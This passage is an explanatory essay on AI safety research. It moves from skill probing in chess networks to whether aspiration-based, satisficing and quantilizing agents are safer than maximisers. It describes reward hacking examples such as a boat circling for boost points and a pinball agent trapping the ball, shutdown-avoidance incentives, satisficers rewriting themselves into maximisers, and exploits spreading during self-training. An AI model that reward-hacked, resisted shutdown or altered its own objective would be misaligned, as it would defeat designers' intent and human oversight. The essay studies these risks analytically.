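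Karvonen looked for such an estimate using *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations. A probe on the larger model's activations between moves 25 and 35 could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 69.3% on an untrained network, so some of this information is available without training the network. Players of similar strength were harder to separate. Probes that predicted the rating itself were off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 on an untrained network.

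To test whether the model uses this information, Karvonen also changed the activations. He averaged them over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and used the difference as a *skill vector* $p$:

$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

where $x$ is the model's activation and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A positive $\alpha$ should make the model play better and a negative one worse. Each version played 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest level, with these win rates:

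| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller model, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger model, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller model, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the vector helped most after random moves. Karvonen suggests that the model predicts weak moves after a chaotic opening because such openings indicate weak players. If so, the vector partly overrides this effect. Subtracting the vector caused a steep drop in wins, but it is easier to damage a network than to improve it. Karvonen found that at least 98% of the moves remained legal, which rules out complete breakdown. He measured only wins, so it isn't known whether the weakened model made the mistakes of weak human players.

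Jiao and colleagues studied what changes inside Maia-2 when it receives a lower rating. The network might no longer represent a threat, or it might still represent the threat but give it less weight when choosing a move. They collected over a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest setting and plays the best move at higher ones. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under attack. The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating.

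Next, they retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's activations into moves, separately for each of 71 concepts. On new positions at the lowest settings, below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Because the last layer can only use what the earlier layers pass on, those layers still carried the information needed for the better moves. A last layer trained only on activations from the highest setting reached 80.0%. Without any retraining, strengthening internal features linked to the relevant concept raised the share to 42.7%, while strengthening randomly chosen features gave 16.3%.

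A last layer trained for one concept did worse than the original on positions about other concepts, except at the lowest settings, so the retraining didn't make Maia-2 a stronger player overall. The concepts describe only the current board, so the weaker settings may still be worse at planning several moves ahead. The title of *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), a study of Maia-3, suggests that processing also differs with skill, with later layers contributing more at higher ratings.

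When the network is used as a sparring partner, it doesn't matter whether it blunders because it fails to represent a threat or despite representing it. The difference does matter to a teacher who wants to know what an 1100-rated pupil understands. Maia-2 can predict the pupil's mistake, but it may represent a threat that the pupil did not see.

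## Whether asking for a set level is safer than maximising

Some researchers want agents that aim at a set level because they expect them to be safer than maximisers. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A reward function only approximates what its designers want.
2. The mismatch does the most harm when an agent pushes the reward to its extreme.
3. An agent that has to obtain a moderate return need not go to that extreme.
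4. Asking for a moderate return is therefore safer than maximising.

### Rewards that miss the point

An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners got its high score by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, lists several such cases of *specification gaming*, also called reward hacking. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a hypothetical program that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

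Theory also suggests that such mismatches are common. *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023) cites work by Skalse and colleagues, who found that a simplified reward is very unlikely to agree with the designers' real goal, even in problems with finitely many states.

To see what maximising a flawed reward does, Carey gave agents one reward and judged them by another:

| Task | Reward the agent received | What counted | What the maximiser did |
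|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | distance to the right | reaching the finish quickly | stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | forward lean | staying up and moving forward | leaned forward and fell |
| Video Pinball | the game's score | the score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | trapped the ball between two bumpers |

All three maximisers earned a lot of reward but did badly on what mattered. Dumas also cites Gao and colleagues, who found that optimising too hard against a learned model of human preferences made performance worse.

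These results support the claim that extremes do harm, but they don't show that moderate amounts are harmless. A hopping robot that has to lean half as far forward as it can may avoid the extreme but just stand at an angle, because the request doesn't require it to hop.

### A moderate score by harmful means

The CoastRunners boat could get half its usual score by circling for half as long. Heitzig and the other SatisfIA researchers, who designed the aspiration algorithm, give a more drastic example, in which an agent has to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could choose at random, with suitable odds, between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming, and the expected temperature would be exactly right. Requiring the agent to hit its target in every episode would rule this out, but the boat could still reach its target score by circling.

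The SatisfIA researchers therefore make a narrower claim. Usually only one policy, or a few nearly equivalent ones, reaches the maximum, while many reach a moderate target. If reaching the maximum requires harm, a maximiser has to cause it. An agent with a moderate target may have harmless alternatives, but something else has to make it choose one. If training favours the behaviour that is easiest to learn, the agent may well settle on the exploit, since driving in a circle is probably easier to learn than racing.

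An agent with a limited target can also come into conflict with people. Suppose a factory agent has to make a million paperclips, and its operators want to switch it off at half a million. Preventing the shutdown would help it reach its target, just as it would help a maximiser make more paperclips.

### Making sure of the target

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, applies this kind of objection to satisficers, which accept any expected total at or above a threshold. He considers a satisficer that can rewrite its own program. If $U$ is the total it cares about, then

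$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximiser acts}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer acts}]$$

unless other agents punish maximisers. Turning itself into a maximiser is therefore one way for the satisficer to reach its threshold. If every other way takes a complicated plan and the rewriting is simple, it is also the easiest way.

A commenter on the post illustrates this with a game show. The player tosses a coin and gets 8 paperclips if she loses. If she wins, she can take 9 paperclips or decline them and get 10. Her threshold is an average of 9. After winning the toss she would accept the 9, because 9 is enough, so her average before the toss is only 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will decline the 9 and average 9. Another commenter replies that she could choose her whole strategy in advance. She would then not need to turn herself into a maximiser, but she would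 still have to play like one, because 9 is the highest average the game allows.

An agent that has to obtain an exact average has less reason to become a maximiser. If its target is 8.8, maximising would give an average of 9 and miss the target. Only a target of 9 would force it to maximise. The target of 8.8 lies 60% of the way from the lowest possible average, 8.5, to the highest, 9. After a win, the aspiration algorithm therefore aims 60% of the way from 9 to 10, which is 9.6, and declines the first prize with a probability of 60%. Its overall average is then 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9.6 = 8.8.

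An agent's incentive to seek control also depends on whether it has to match the target in each game or only on average. Suppose the target is 100 points, and there is a 2% chance that someone switches the game off while the score is still 0. For an agent that minimises its error in each game, this adds 0.02 × 100 = 2 points to the expected error, so the agent gains by blocking the switch. An agent that only needs the right average can aim for about 102 points in the other games, so it is indifferent between blocking the switch and leaving it alone. But if the game allows at most 100 points, this agent can't make up the loss and can meet the target only by blocking the switch.

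Limiting the reward doesn't remove the problem either. Armstrong notes that an agent whose reward stops growing at a certain number of paperclips may obsessively count the ones it has. Commenters add that a satisficer might build a maximiser, which could keep running after the satisficer has met its target. The SatisfIA researchers see the need for a rule against causing others to maximise, but leave it outside their project.

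These objections are theoretical and concern agents that can plan around people or change their own programs. A return-conditioned imitator need not do either. It would resist interruption mainly if the players in its training data did, or if its network behaved unexpectedly in a new situation.

### Spending the freedom on safety criteria

A moderate target leaves the agent some choice of action at each move. Dima and colleagues propose that their algorithm use this choice to favour safer actions while still meeting the target, and they suggest several criteria for choosing.

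One is the *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. The agent computes it backwards from the end of the episode:

$$H(s) = \log \sum_a e^{H(s,a)}, \qquad H(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\big[-\log p(s' \mid s,a) + H(s')\big]$$

where $H$ is 0 when the episode is over. If an agent enters a room with two buttons, each of which ends the episode in its own way, the potential there is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. In a room with eight such buttons, it is $\log 8 \approx 2.08$. An agent that keeps this number low avoids positions from which a fault could have many different outcomes. The number doesn't measure how bad those outcomes are, so a room with a single disastrous button has a potential of 0.

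Another criterion is the agent's distance from a default policy, such as one learned from people doing similar tasks. If the agent takes an action half the time and people take it 1% of the time, that action adds $\log(0.5/0.01) \approx 3.9$ to this distance.

Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any of these measures, because a measure of safety can be as flawed as a reward. They instead combine them into a penalty $g(a)$ and choose at random:

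$$\pi(a) \propto e^{-\beta g(a)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the agent takes an action with a penalty of 3.9 about one fiftieth as often as one with no penalty. Some researchers consider random choice a safeguard in itself, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

The SatisfIA researchers use a small example to show how sensible rules for avoiding extreme actions can fail. An agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. One rule is to keep the number still to collect near the middle of what remains possible, which makes the agent harvest the maximum of six apples on each of the first two days. The other is to choose moderate daily harvests, which makes the agent do nothing for four days, harvest two apples on the fifth and then six on each of the last two. Both rules fail because they account for only one step ahead. The disordering potential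 covers more steps, but calculating it requires the probabilities of everything that might happen.

A user can also add a particular harmful event to the aspiration's criteria and limit its probability to, say, 1%. The algorithm's guarantee then covers that event, but not events that the user didn't list.

The paper's numerical tests measured how quickly the algorithm finds its reference policies, not whether the safety criteria prevent harm. The SatisfIA project also assumes that the agent's decision rule must be written by hand rather than learned in training. Its guarantees therefore don't apply to a Decision Transformer or GROOT-2, whose decision rule is a trained network.

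### Choosing at random among good runs

The MIRI announcement was for a paper by Jessica Taylor, who proposed a different kind of limited agent, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a *base distribution* over actions or whole policies, such as the ones people normally choose. It ranks these options by reward, keeps the top share $q$ and picks from that share at random, with the same relative frequencies as in the base distribution. With $q = 0.1$, it picks from the best 10%. With $q = 1$, it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser restricted to the options in that distribution.

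No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. Let $D(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$, $Q_q(a)$ the quantilizer's probability, and $c(a) \ge 0$ a cost that the reward leaves out. If the base distribution has an average cost of at most $k$, then

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{k}{q}$$

Suppose one human strategy in 1,000 does 100 points of damage and the rest do none, so the average is 0.1. A 10% quantilizer does at most 1 point of damage on average, and a 1% quantilizer does at most 10. For a 0.1% quantilizer ($q = 0.001$) the limit is 100, which allows the agent to do the damage every time.

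This bound holds even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is. Carey restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee if we know only that the base distribution's average hidden cost is limited. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition behind that assumption: teachers may forget to mention a mistake when specifying the reward, but they shouldn't often make it themselves. Carey also proves that either plain imitation or plain maximising has the best guarantee if hidden costs are limited but the reward leaves out benefits that may be arbitrarily large. If hidden costs and benefits are both unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee.

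A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes a simpler quantilizer that draws $N$ actions from the base distribution and takes the best. This makes no action more than $N$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the average cost is at most $Nk$.

Carey also built approximate quantilizers by cloning the human games with the highest rewards. They beat the maximiser on all three tasks. In Hopper, cloning the top 1% also worked much better than imitating all the human games, but in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The Video Pinball result is awkward for the theory, because that was the only task where the guarantee applied. A shortage of examples may be part of the reason, since the top 1% is about 38 games in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. In a discussion at Forethought, a research organisation,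 a contributor says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### What a target return inherits from the recordings

A similar bound applies to agents that imitate runs with a requested return. If a share $\alpha$ of the recorded runs had that return, an exact imitator in a game without chance produces only those runs, each $1/\alpha$ times as often as in the recordings. Its average hidden cost is then at most $k/\alpha$, where $k$ is the average cost in the recordings. In a game with chance and several moves, the factor can exceed $1/\alpha$, because the agent selects for the requested return again after each piece of bad luck.

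The bound depends on how rare the requested return is, not on how high it is. A score that 10% of the recorded runs reached allows ten times the recorded cost, and a score that 0.1% reached allows a thousand times. High scores are dangerous for a further reason, which is that exploits often produce them. Consider 1,000 recorded games of Video Pinball, with invented figures:

| Requested score | Recorded games with that score | Games that trap the ball | Share of the agent's games that trap the ball |
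|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Very high | 20 | 15 | 75% |

Requesting a level near the top of the recorded range reproduces much of the maximiser's behaviour. The bound does not cover requests beyond that range, because there are no recorded runs to imitate.

Marks argues in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* that conditioned imitators have several advantages when the recordings come from people. They learn from finished games, so they can't break anything while they learn. The recordings also contain preferences that nobody wrote into the reward. If no human player knocks over vases, the agent is unlikely to do so, even if breaking one would earn many points. Such agents also seldom try anything new, including new ways to cheat or to resist being switched off.

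Marks presents these points as suggestive arguments and lists reasons for doubt. An unfamiliar situation may lead to unfamiliar behaviour, and a harmful policy may differ only slightly from a good one. The source of the recordings matters too. Marks writes that Decision Transformers typically learn from human play, but the Atari agents of Chen and colleagues and of Cai and colleagues learned from recordings of DQN, which was trained to maximise its score. An agent that stays close to those recordings imitates a maximiser in training, including any exploits it found.

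### When the agent trains on its own games

An agent that only imitates people can hardly play much better than the best of them. The Online Decision Transformer therefore adds its own games to the recordings and continues to train. In analysing how this affects safety, Marks first distinguishes two ways of setting the agent's target. A fixed target makes the agent resemble a satisficer. He favours a target that stays at, say, the 95th percentile of the current recordings, which makes the agent resemble a quantilizer.

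A moving target can weaken the link to human play quickly. Suppose an exploit gives the top score and occurs in 0.1% of the human games. At each round, the agent learns to imitate the top 5% of its current recordings. If the imitation is exact, the share of its games that use the exploit grows as follows:

| Round | Train only on the latest games | Keep half human games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
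| 2 | 40% | 21% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

Marks suggests keeping a fixed proportion of human games, for instance half, to stop the agent from drifting too far. In this example, that slows the growth in the second round but doesn't prevent the takeover. Preventing it would require more than 95% of the games to be human. Real training moves more gradually, and Marks hopes the agent would use a new behaviour rarely and hesitantly for long enough that people could notice it and rate it low. This depends on people recognising the exploit while it is still rare.

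By the same arithmetic, the exploit's share of games doesn't grow when the target is fixed. If 2% of the recorded games with the requested score use the exploit, 2% of the agent's games will too, and training on those games leaves the share at 2%. However, the agent doesn't improve beyond its target.

Marks is more nervous about a third method, which favours high returns exponentially. If $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the probability of run $\tau$ in the recordings and $R(\tau)$ its return, the agent produces it with probability

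$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)}$$

This is also the policy that maximises expected return minus the KL divergence from the recordings. Subtracting this divergence as a penalty is a common way to keep a network close to its starting point during training. The penalty doesn't set a fixed limit on how much more likely a run can become than it was in the recordings. If a one-in-a-million run scores 20 points more than the rest, which all score the same, the agent produces it in 99.8% of its games. A 5% quantilizer would produce it in at most 20 games in a million. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer's bonus for high returns has the same exponential form, though its scaling limits the effect.

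Marks proposes experiments but reports no results from them. One would test whether an agent that trains on its own games discovers a known trick for unlimited points in Qbert, and how suddenly it starts using the trick. Another would use a small simulated garden where the agent can put a bucket on its head instead of watering the tomatoes.

### What the tests measured

Dumas's experiments from 2023 were an early attempt to train networks to aim for a set return instead of the maximum. In one version of DQN, the user chose a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent aimed for an expected return that fraction of the way from the worst action to the best:

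$$\min_a Q(s,a) + \lambda\big(\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)\big)$$

The resulting scores were hard to predict. The average return rose in proportion to $\lambda$ in a game of repeated choices between slot machines, but roughly with $\lambda^2$ in a small boat-racing game, where $\lambda = 0.5$ gave about a quarter of the best return. An agent with $\lambda$ below 1 wouldn't fully maximise, but Dumas warns that it might come close enough to exploit the reward.

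Dumas then let the user enter the return directly. Rescaling the aspiration after each move, as the later planning algorithm does, made training unstable. Rescaling needs accurate estimates of how much each action is worth, whereas a maximiser only has to identify the best action. Subtracting each reward from the target was more stable. When two separately trained networks supplied the upper and lower limits, rescaling caught up with subtraction after a million steps on the slot machines and the boat race, but it still did badly when the agent had to cross an empty room.

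All these experiments measured how much return the agents obtained, not whether a lower target made them less likely to exploit a faulty reward. The same is true of two recent studies of target-following, the Pong experiments of Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) and the robot experiments of Yang and Zhang (2026). A small return error shows that the user controls the score, but it doesn't show that the user controls how the agent gets it. Wachi and colleagues (2025) came closer to a safety test by setting a separate limit on cost, but that limit covers only costs the designer has already defined.

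A direct test would use a game with a known exploit and count how often it is used by an agent asked for a set score and by an early checkpoint of a maximiser that happens to reach the same score. A fully trained maximiser would be a less fair comparison, because it plays at a different level. If the early checkpoint uses the exploit just as rarely as the agent given a target, the lower score explains the safety, and asking for that score adds no further protection.
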